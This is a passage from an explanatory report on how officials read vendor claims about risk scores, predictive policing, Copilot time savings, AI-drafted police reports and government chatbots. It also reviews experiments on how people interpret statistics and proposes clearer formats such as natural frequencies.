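| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
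| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica stressed the second row, which shows that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe's researchers replied with the kind of comparison in the last row. They found that black and white defendants flagged by COMPAS were about equally likely to reoffend, so in their view a high score meant the same thing for both groups.

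#### Why both sides had true numbers

Both figures come from the same data, and they conflict because the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a score flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them, plus 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The score flags 120 of them, plus 80 of the 800 who don't, a false positive rate of 10%. Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged people who reoffend, is the same for both groups, while ProPublica's, the false positive rate, is four times as high for the first.

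The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from the definitions. If p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates, a risk score with the same PPV and sensitivity for both must have different false positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but then either PPV or sensitivity will differ between the groups. When a vendor promises that a risk score is "fair", the buyer therefore needs to ask which measure the vendor chose.

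Statistics alone can't settle the choice between them, because a judge deciding how much weight to give a high score needs to know how often it is right, while a defendant who would never reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway. The base rates in the table measure new charges rather than new crimes, so if police arrest black residents more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing.

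ProPublica's data also had a flaw. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the team had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates hardly changed, so ProPublica's main finding still held, but the share of flagged people who reoffended was lower than either side had thought.

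#### Was the score any better than a guess?

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people recruited online or a simple formula, a question that a buyer might have asked first. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and earlier record, and predicted who would reoffend. Individual participants were right about 63% of the time on average, and the majority vote of 20 people was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

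Someone who predicted that no defendant would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time in ProPublica's data. An accuracy of 65% is a modest improvement on that.

The comparison somewhat favored the untrained people, because the researchers told them after each answer whether they had been right. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and found that people did worse than the algorithm without this feedback, which judges rarely get. The result for the two-factor formula is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that agencies were paying for a long questionnaire that added very little to two facts already in the file.

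#### The warnings in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the trial judge mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community. He appealed, partly because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not challenge it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

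The court also required every report containing a score to carry warnings:

- The developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The score compares the defendant with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.
- Agencies have to keep checking and adjusting the tool as populations change.

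Another warning is that COMPAS scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. A high score means that a certain share of people with similar answers went on to reoffend, but the trial judge spoke as if the score had established a fact about Loomis himself. This may not have affected the sentence, since the judge later said he would have given the same one without the score.

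None of the warnings includes the reoffending rate for people with high scores. A judge who has read them all knows to be careful but still doesn't know whether that rate is four in ten or eight in ten. The warning about Wisconsin's population also describes a failure by state officials, who adopted the tool statewide without finishing a local check. Judges therefore had no local evidence to misread.

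### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold software that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes were likely to happen. The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. When Captain David Guarino explained the purchase to reporters for The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), he said he supposed the department had wanted to get better at cutting crime, and he didn't mention any test result.

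The software issued 80 predictions a day. Each was for one type of crime, during a police shift of more than 11 hours, in a box about 500 feet across. Reporters compared 23,631 of these predictions from 2018 with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%.

That result is less of a failure than it sounds, because the software made 80 predictions a day and there were far fewer crimes to predict. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in the same period, or slightly more than one a day. If every one of them had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. Nearly all of the predictions had to be wrong, like the weapon scanner's alarms.

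The share of crimes it predicted is more informative, at 10% (34 of the 336 crimes). It predicted 14% of robberies and serious assaults (20 of 139) and 7% of burglaries (8 of 116). Some crimes never reach the police, so the true success rate could be somewhat higher.

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". This seems too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the reporters generously used boxes 600 feet across, each covering about 0.2% of the city. If the 5,722 robbery and assault boxes had been placed at random, about 3 would have matched a reported crime, but Geolitica's matched 32 times. For burglaries, the software was perhaps two or three times as good as chance.

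But beating random darts is a very low standard. Crime clusters in small areas, and one study of Seattle found half of all reported incidents on 4.5% of the city's blocks. An officer with a map of last year's robberies would also beat the darts, at no cost. In Elgin, Illinois, another customer, the police chief wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. When her department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime, which a buyer would have wanted to know before signing.

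Even perfect predictions would not have prevented more crime in Plainfield, because the police did not act on them. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said that every visit was a coincidence. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Guarino said.

Geolitica also used the department as evidence for other buyers. Its website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not recognise the incident. One close match is to be expected among thousands of predictions, and a police chief elsewhere who relied on the quotation would have been misled about both the software's accuracy and the department's use of it.

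The record better supports the view that officials failed to ask for evidence than that they misread it. Nobody seems to have asked how often Geolitica's predictions came true, or what officers would do with 80 of them a day. The company planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers.

### Which systems get audited?

These cases can't show how often government systems fail, because people mostly investigate systems they already suspect. Michigan's review followed court cases, a federal inquiry and pressure from a congressman. If auditors examined only the worst tenth of systems, they could find serious faults in every one they examined even if the rest worked well.

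Access to data also affects which systems get audited. The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of where officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield supplied more than a day or two's worth. Plainfield may not be typical, since it hardly used the software and had little to lose by releasing its records. Rotterdam sent reporters key information by accident, as Feathers (2023) explains in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, and most cities disclose much less. So the audited systems might be worse than average, because scandals attract auditors, or better than average, because the most secretive governments never get audited.

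An audit office can reduce the problem by choosing systems to examine before anyone complains. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits the national government, did this in *Algoritmes getoetst*. It checked nine government algorithms, including simple ones, against a single list of requirements. Three met all the basic requirements. Nine systems are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the auditors did not pick them at random. The requirements covered matters such as privacy, security and who is responsible for the algorithm, so a system could meet all of them and still make poor predictions.

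Of the systems in this section, COMPAS came closest to performing as its developer claimed. Northpointe's 2009 study reported AUCs mostly above 0.70, and Dressel and Farid independently measured about 0.70 in Broward County. An official who had read the 2009 study carefully would have known fairly accurately how well COMPAS ranks defendants. They would not have learned that its errors fell more heavily on black defendants who never reoffended, or that a formula with two inputs could predict reoffending just as well.

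## How well do claims of saved time and helpful chatbots hold up?

No one can check a claim like "saves 26 minutes a day" directly, the way an auditor can check a weapon scanner's alarm by opening the bag. The claim compares how long a person's work took with the tool to how long the same work would have taken that day without it, and only the first can be measured.

The cheapest way to estimate how long work would have taken without the tool is self-report, which means asking users how much time they think they saved. A better way is to compare them with a control group of similar people who do the same work without the tool. The two groups have to be closely matched, which is hard when the users are volunteers. People who ask for an AI licence tend to be keener on AI than their colleagues, so they may get more out of it and also be readier to praise it.

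Even when a tool does save time, an agency may not get more work done. A caseworker who drafts letters 26 minutes faster will close no more cases if every case is waiting for documents from claimants.

### The 26 minutes

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts an AI assistant into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The well-known figure for the time it saves comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial that gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 UK government organisations from October to December 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they estimated their daily saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". The analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

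The 26 minutes is an average of guesses by about 36% of licence holders. They were probably heavier users than the rest, since only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while usage data showed about 20% of licence holders inactive over a month. If everyone who skipped the survey had saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes. That is surely too low, and counting answers in the top range as only 60 minutes may have lowered the 26-minute average. But the trial had no control group, so there is no way to tell how far off the guesses were.

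The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, also studied its own 1,000 Copilot licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relies mainly on 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers, in which people recorded a week's Copilot tasks. For each task, they recorded how long it took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot.

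The diary also asked participants whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss, which changed the results a lot.

| Task | Hours saved, as first reported | Hours saved, after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
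| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of those tasks gives a rough total for the week. This works out to nearly an hour a day per diary before the adjustments and about 25 minutes after them. The adjusted figure is almost the same as the cross-government one, so the two studies closely agree on how much time users think they save.

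As well as asking users what they thought, department staff watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for the others. They also made slides almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the non-users' slides. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, even though the diaries had shown a substantial time saving on data analysis. With only 11 people spread over four tasks, one person who was very good with spreadsheets could have changed the result, and the department treats these figures as supplementary.

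The study's best-known finding is that there was no "robust evidence" that saved time led to higher productivity. The department says that productivity gains were not a key aim and that it collected little data on them, so the finding isn't proof that Copilot is unhelpful. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in users' productivity, but only six took part in that part of the research. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

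A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), had a proper comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users in early 2025 and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. Licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and adjusting for enthusiasm helps only as far as a questionnaire can measure it. Nobody had measured anything before the trial, and all the outcomes were still self-reported.

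The 19-minute figure is also odd. In the same analysis, the saving is 26 minutes for searching and 25 for writing emails, so 19 minutes is probably an average across the eight tasks studied, not a total for the day. But saving 19 minutes on each of eight tasks would add up to about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

All three studies tested Copilot as it was between October 2024 and March 2025, and the cross-government report does not name the model behind it. An official who quotes the 26 minutes in a business case today is citing a result for an old version of Copilot, and the current version may well save more time.

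### How ministers and Microsoft used the figures

The Government Digital Service warned in the body and conclusions of its report that its figures were self-reported and that it could not tell how people had used the time saved. The summary at the front states, without these warnings, that participants "saved an average of 26 minutes a day".

Ministers repeated the summary's version. The written statement *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025) calls the methodology "robust" and the time savings "strong", though it mentions that 17% of users noticed no clear saving. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day", according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

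Microsoft turned the trial's estimate of 13 working days a year into "nearly two weeks", which understates it, since 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks. Microsoft's sales webinar *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI* presents the trial under the heading "Independent Evaluation". The evaluators were independent of Microsoft, but a buyer could easily mistake the heading for a sign that somebody had measured the time saved.

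The trade department's officials were selective too. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), a blog post announcing the study, lists the 72% satisfaction rate, the tasks on which Copilot saved time and some on which it didn't. It doesn't mention that evidence on productivity was missing, which a budget officer would probably most want to know.

*Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) quotes the minister Andrew Western saying the welfare department's trial had shown "what's possible when we embrace new technology thoughtfully". Microsoft's UK chief executive went further and said that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered". None of the three studies measured what impact the saved time had.

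### AI-written police reports

Police reports are better for testing a time-saving claim because police computers record when an officer opens and submits each report. Axon, which dominates the US market for body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns the camera's audio into a draft narrative for the officer to correct and approve.

When Axon launched Draft One in 2024, a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, said that his agency had seen an "82% decrease in time spent writing reports", Police Magazine reported. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates. KQED reports a smaller cut at the same department, from 23 minutes without the tool to 8 minutes with it, or 65%. By October 2026, Axon was claiming on its website that the tool halves writing time (Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’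 reports* (2026)).

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran the first experiment on the question, with the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 43 others to write reports as usual. Everyone had agreed to take part, so keenness could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers used the department's records to time 755 reports.

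They found no significant saving, but their main estimate is far too imprecise to settle much by itself. The AI group finished an estimated 30 minutes faster, with a 95% confidence interval from about 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. That range includes the saving of about 91 minutes that an 82% cut would have produced. Report times varied enormously, and a few very long ones can heavily influence the estimate.

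The additional analyses are much more convincing. One used the logarithm of the time, which limits the influence of very long reports, and put the effect between roughly 20% faster and 20% slower. When another excluded the longest 5% of reports, the AI group was about 3 minutes slower, and a saving of more than about 4 minutes on a 47-minute report looks unlikely. A comparison using a full year of records, covering 6,084 reports, also found no significant difference. The trial is strong evidence against a time saving of 82% or even 50% in Manchester, but weaker evidence against a saving of a couple of minutes.

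Part of the gap between Axon's claim and the trial's result may come from a difference in what was timed. Draft One writes only the narrative, while the Manchester trial timed the whole report, including separate entries for every witness and piece of property. Still, if the tool had saved Manchester's officers the 15 minutes that Fort Collins reported, the analysis that excluded the longest reports should have detected it. Other possible explanations are that many officers already used templates for common offences, that they needed time to check the draft, and that they were new to the tool and had been trained with a 17-minute video. The trial also covered only one department.

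Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025), and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Some of them may have been right, if others lost time and the average didn't change. But a department that had relied on a survey, as the British government did, would have concluded that the tool saved time, even though its computer records showed no average saving. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial, told Proof News that the tool takes less thinking, and that this "feels like time savings". Less tiring work has some value to a police chief, but it doesn't give officers more time for patrol.

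Axon told Proof News that its figures come from the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, but like the 26-minute figure, it was not measured against a control group.

#### Newer evidence

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said they had hoped it would save significant time but found that it didn't, partly because officers had to review each draft, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

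In England, Hertfordshire's police piloted a different tool, which turned video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that statements from the tool's first version were harder to read than officers' own, and that the AI sometimes made things up. The tool also added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by Adams quoted by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation.

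Writing reports faster is of little use if the reports are worse. In a follow-up to the Manchester trial, Adams and his co-researchers had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 of its reports without knowing which had used AI. The supervisors saw no clear difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. That accuracy difference is only just statistically significant, and the ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to expert readers, not whether they matched the footage.

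The mistakes can be serious. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026 that an officer testing Draft One on a past case noticed that it described earlier threats against a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there were none (Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*). One error doesn't give an error rate, but it shows why officers need to check the drafts, and checking may use up much of the time the tool was promised to save.

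In an experiment reported in *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote a short essay with an AI assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, because they spent time weighing its suggestions. An official who hears that AI "writes a third of the text" should therefore not expect it to cut writing time by a third.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the Manchester result doesn't rule out that a current model would make fewer mistakes or also fill in the data fields. But a better model wouldn't by itself make Axon's claims true, and Adams told the ACLU that no independent evaluation yet supports what vendors are telling police departments. He did cite one modest success from medicine, where AI note-taking saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

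Some departments get the tool without having to decide whether it saves time. An assistant chief in Kennewick, Washington, told Proof News that a new contract for Axon's cameras and Tasers would have cost about the same with or without the AI features. The department took the features but has not yet turned them on.

### What a fair test would take

The Manchester trial had no outside funding. The researchers calculated that they needed about 351 reports per group to detect a saving of 10 minutes. A medium-sized police department can produce that many fairly quickly. The department's software already recorded the times, which would otherwise have been the expensive part.

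A government office with more volunteers than licences could do much the same by drawing lots. The losers become a control group that is just as keen as the winners. The office then needs an objective measure, such as the time from opening a case to closing it, including time spent checking and correcting. To learn about productivity, it also has to count finished work and how much of it comes back with mistakes. The welfare department gave out its licences first come, first served. A lottery would have taken almost no extra effort and made the 19-minute figure far more believable.

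Time saved on emails and meetings is harder to measure, since nobody logs how long it takes to write a good email. The trade department watched 11 people do set tasks, which would be a reasonable substitute with 100 people.

### What public employees report

Surveys are still useful for learning who uses AI and how they feel about it. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (November 2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025, so the answers concern the AI tools of that time. Of those surveyed, 68% had used generative AI (AI that produces text or images) at work. In the UK the share was 55%, up from 22% in the researchers' 2023 survey.

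About 80% of users said that generative AI made them more productive. The researchers describe this as very similar to the 2023 result, although the models had improved a great deal since then. Asking whether AI helps, rather than how much, would miss most of that improvement. About 30% of users, and more than half of those in South Africa, also said that AI had raised what was expected of them. If managers respond to saved time by assigning more work, output may rise without the employee getting any of the 26 minutes back.

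The sample came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and the researchers did not weight it to match each country's workforce. People who take online surveys probably use AI more than the average nurse or housing officer. Even so, the gap is large in the European Union countries, where 65% of respondents used generative AI but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Many public employees had evidently decided that AI was useful before any procurement officer considered the question.

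### Two chatbots for the public

A chatbot's helpfulness to residents depends first on whether its answers are right. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, in October 2023 to help business owners. The city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 The Markup reported that the chatbot's answers would lead people to break the law. They included claims that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

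The city's promise was about where the chatbot got its information, but a chatbot can search accurate pages and still give a wrong answer. The Markup's reporters chose their questions, so their results don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But these were basic questions for a New York landlord or employer, and a city lawyer could have found the same mistakes in an afternoon before the launch.

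Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, defended the chatbot as a pilot, and the city kept it online with stronger warnings not to rely on it for legal advice. Those warnings left shopkeepers to check its answers, even though they had asked because they didn't know the law. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, calling it practically unusable and putting its cost at about half a million dollars. A chatbot built on a 2026 model would very likely do better on the same questions, but the city would still need to test it on them.

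In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot that its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented as a personal assistant for every student. Ed was supposed to tell students and parents about grades, attendance and missing homework, and to recommend learning materials, all in about 100 languages. The vendor, AllHere, was a small company that had started out sending text messages to reduce absences. Its contract was worth up to $6 million, and the district had paid about half of that when AllHere furloughed most of its staff in June 2024. The district then took the chatbot offline.

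In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They alleged that she had told investors the company earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and had falsely claimed big school districts as customers. Many officials judge a product by its other customers, which exposes them to false claims about who those customers are.

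The charges concern what she told investors, not whether Ed worked. An official could not have learned anything about AllHere's accounts by studying Ed's answers, or about the answers by checking the accounts. Ed was available for only about three months, too short a time to find out whether it improved students' attendance or learning.

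## What does research on risk communication say about readers like these?

Interviews and audits rarely reveal how an official interpreted a performance figure before buying. An experiment can, because the researcher chooses the figure and knows which conclusions it supports. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which procurement officials or public managers had to say what an AI vendor's performance claim showed. Johnson and colleagues list ways of helping governments assess such information as a topic for future research.

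A few experiments have studied related questions. *AI adoption in public administration* tested how willing public managers were to use AI for internal management and found them mostly sceptical. This measured their attitude to AI, not their ability to judge a test result. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer studied how people choose between a more accurate system and a more transparent one. That is closer to a purchasing decision, but it concerns what people want from a system, and someone can want accuracy without knowing what an accuracy figure means.

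The rest of the evidence applies by analogy. Some of it comes from studies of officials reading evidence about social programmes, and much of it from studies of patients, students and members of the public reading about medical risks.

### Officials reading evidence about public programmes

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) surveyed 1,713 employees of US cities and counties in November 2025. Each person saw four tables, each comparing two invented programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The tables covered 15 topics, such as effect size, cost and evaluation method, and the researchers filled them in at random. Participants then chose which programme, if either, they would recommend.

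| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable ones | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (could be chance) |

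These officials were about as impressed by a large effect from a focus group as by one from a randomised experiment, even though a focus group cannot show that a programme reduced evictions. They also rated the evidence about a third of a standard deviation more trustworthy when the effect was large, although nothing else about the evaluation had changed. If officials read AI claims in the same way, the 82% time saving that police officers in Fort Collins estimated for themselves would persuade them as much as an 82% saving from a controlled trial.

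Large effects were also over 10 points more likely to lead to a recommendation when described as percentage changes than as percentage points or standard deviations. In the housing version, a large effect lowered the fictional city's eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, which is a drop of 1.5 percentage points, or 25%.

Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and participants were more educated and more often Democrats than local government staff in general. No real money was at stake. But frontline staff and managers gave similar answers, so there is no obvious reason to expect budget officers to answer very differently.

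Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal officials for the highest price at which they would fund each of six hypothetical programmes. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 employees of 22 agencies took part. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step towards it.

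Doubling a programme's impact raised the price officials would pay by only about 26%. If they had valued the programme in proportion to its impact, the price would have doubled, which economists call an elasticity of 1. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, and the public's was lower still, at 0.21.

Some of this may reflect what officials care about. A minister may want to launch a programme whether it reaches 10,000 people or 20,000. But two simple aids changed the answers without adding any facts about impact, so the difficulty of the task must have been part of the problem. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and doubling the impact then raised the price by about 50%. A calculator that turned the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised the elasticity by 0.20.

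The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that in the experiment on the general public, the side-by-side display produced a gain of 0.25 and the calculator a gain of 0.17. Using both roughly doubled the benefit.

Differences in the task may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Spohn and colleagues, whose officials cared about the size of an effect more than anything else. Those officials were choosing between two programmes on the same screen, which helped in Toma and Bell's experiment, and they only had to tell a large effect from a small or absent one. Putting a value on an effect is harder. An official may see that 94% accuracy is better than 91% without knowing whether the difference is worth another £200,000 a year.

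Procurement committees could easily copy both aids. A committee that reads one long offer after another could put the vendors' error rates in adjacent columns, if the vendors had used the same test cases. It could also divide each system's price by the number of cases the system would handle correctly.

#### Good news and uncertainty

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examines how people change their minds when they see a new result. The study's 400 participants came mainly from workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

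Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. The researchers then showed them two study results, one two percentage points above or below what they expected, and asked them to assign the probabilities again. Someone who expects a gain of 2 points, sees a result of 4 and moves to 3 has given the new result a weight of 0.5. Participants gave good news 0.17 more weight than bad news in one of the main analyses. In a stricter analysis, the difference was 0.08 and could have been due to chance. The answers were noisy, as only 55% of the weights fell between 0 and 1, where they should be.

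People also paid too little attention to the confidence interval, the range that shows how precise an estimate is, though this result was significant in only one of three analyses. In a separate task, people who saw wide intervals for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less of a small fund. The researchers roughly estimate that a correct reading would have reduced its share by 14.5 points. They calculate that a typical participant who had read six studies would expect an effect about 9% too large and be too sure of it.

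Researchers showed much the same habits as policymakers, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. A procurement committee therefore can't assume that its one data scientist is free of these habits.

Sample sizes seem to convey a result's precision better than intervals do. Vivalt and Coville had 877 online workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision. A perfectly rational bidder would have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least. Actual bids fell only from 22 to 17 when an interval described the precision, and only from 26 to 15 when the equivalent sample size did. The workers also bid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, though both carry the same information.

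A school board would probably learn more about the weapon scanner described earlier from "missed 10 of 24 large knives" than from "missed 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 61%", because most people can see that 24 tries is not many.

#### Reading through prior beliefs

An official can also misread a simple table because the right answer is unwelcome. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians figures on user satisfaction with two suppliers of a public service and asked which supplier did better. When one supplier was public and the other private, between 84% and 98% answered correctly if the correct answer suited their views on privatisation, compared with 38% to 61% if it went against them.

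*Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, from Aarhus University, reports that the pattern held for schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance, and that ordinary voters did about the same. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken the effect of prior attitudes, but the effect grew stronger, probably because readers had more figures to choose from.

The subjects were elected politicians and the topic was an old party quarrel. A procurement officer may not feel strongly about translation software, but many people feel strongly about AI. The Danish result suggests that an enthusiast could miss a bad error rate, and a sceptic a good one, in the same test report. Adding another 40 pages to the report might make both readers more likely to misread it.

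### Rewriting the vendor's sentence

Suppose a vendor sells software that looks for fraud in benefit claims. Its offer might describe the software like this:

> Our system detects 90% of fraudulent claims, with a false positive rate of only 5%.

An office where 2% of claims are fraudulent could rewrite the sentence using counts:

> Of every 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. The system flags 180 of those, and it also flags 490 honest claims. So of the 670 claims it flags, 180 are fraudulent.

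Both versions describe the same product. The first leaves out the base rate, and even an official who knows it must combine three percentages to work out that most flagged claimants are honest. The second uses natural frequencies, which are counts made by dividing one group of cases step by step into smaller groups.

The best-known experiments come from medicine. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems about diagnostic tests. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles found much lower averages, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

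Natural frequencies help a great deal, but three-quarters of readers given them still get the problem wrong. In those experiments, readers have to work out the final answer, 180 out of 670, themselves. A buyer can require the vendor to print the final answer in its offer.

Writing "3 in 10" instead of "30%" helps much less. Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz tested several formats for presenting the benefits and harms of drugs on nearly 3,000 American adults and found that plain percentages did slightly better than frequencies. Natural frequencies have their advantage when the reader must combine a base rate with error rates. Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues analyse such problems as different views of a single two-by-two table of counts, which explains why people so easily confuse the percentage of frauds that the system flags with the percentage of flagged cases that are frauds.

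#### Compared with what?

The vendor's sentence also doesn't mention how well the office does now. With invented figures for the office's present checks, the comparison might look like this:

| Per 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent | Present checks | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims found | 120 | 180 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 80 | 20 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 300 | 490 |

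A salesperson could accurately describe this as "75% less undetected fraud", since missed frauds fall from 80 to 20, but that is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the office finds 60 more frauds in every 10,000 claims and investigates another 190 honest people. A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues combined experiments on such wording. Readers found the same medical benefit more persuasive as a relative reduction than as an absolute one, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The local officials who preferred percentage changes reacted much as patients and doctors do.

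The table borrows its layout from the drug facts box, which Schwartz and Woloshin designed for prescription medicines. The box lists outcomes for people who took the drug beside outcomes for people who took a placebo or another drug. In two randomised trials from 2009, which they ran with Gilbert Welch, about 450 American adults saw either the box or the small-print summary from real drug advertisements. In one trial, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of people with the summary. In the other, 72% of people with the box could say how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% of the others.

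These effects are very large by the standards of this research, which may be partly because the advertisements' summary was so poor. The box also depends on clinical trials that had a comparison group and counted the harms. A vendor that has never tested its fraud software against caseworkers could not fill in half of the columns, though the layout would at least make the gap hard to overlook.

#### Words such as "rarely"

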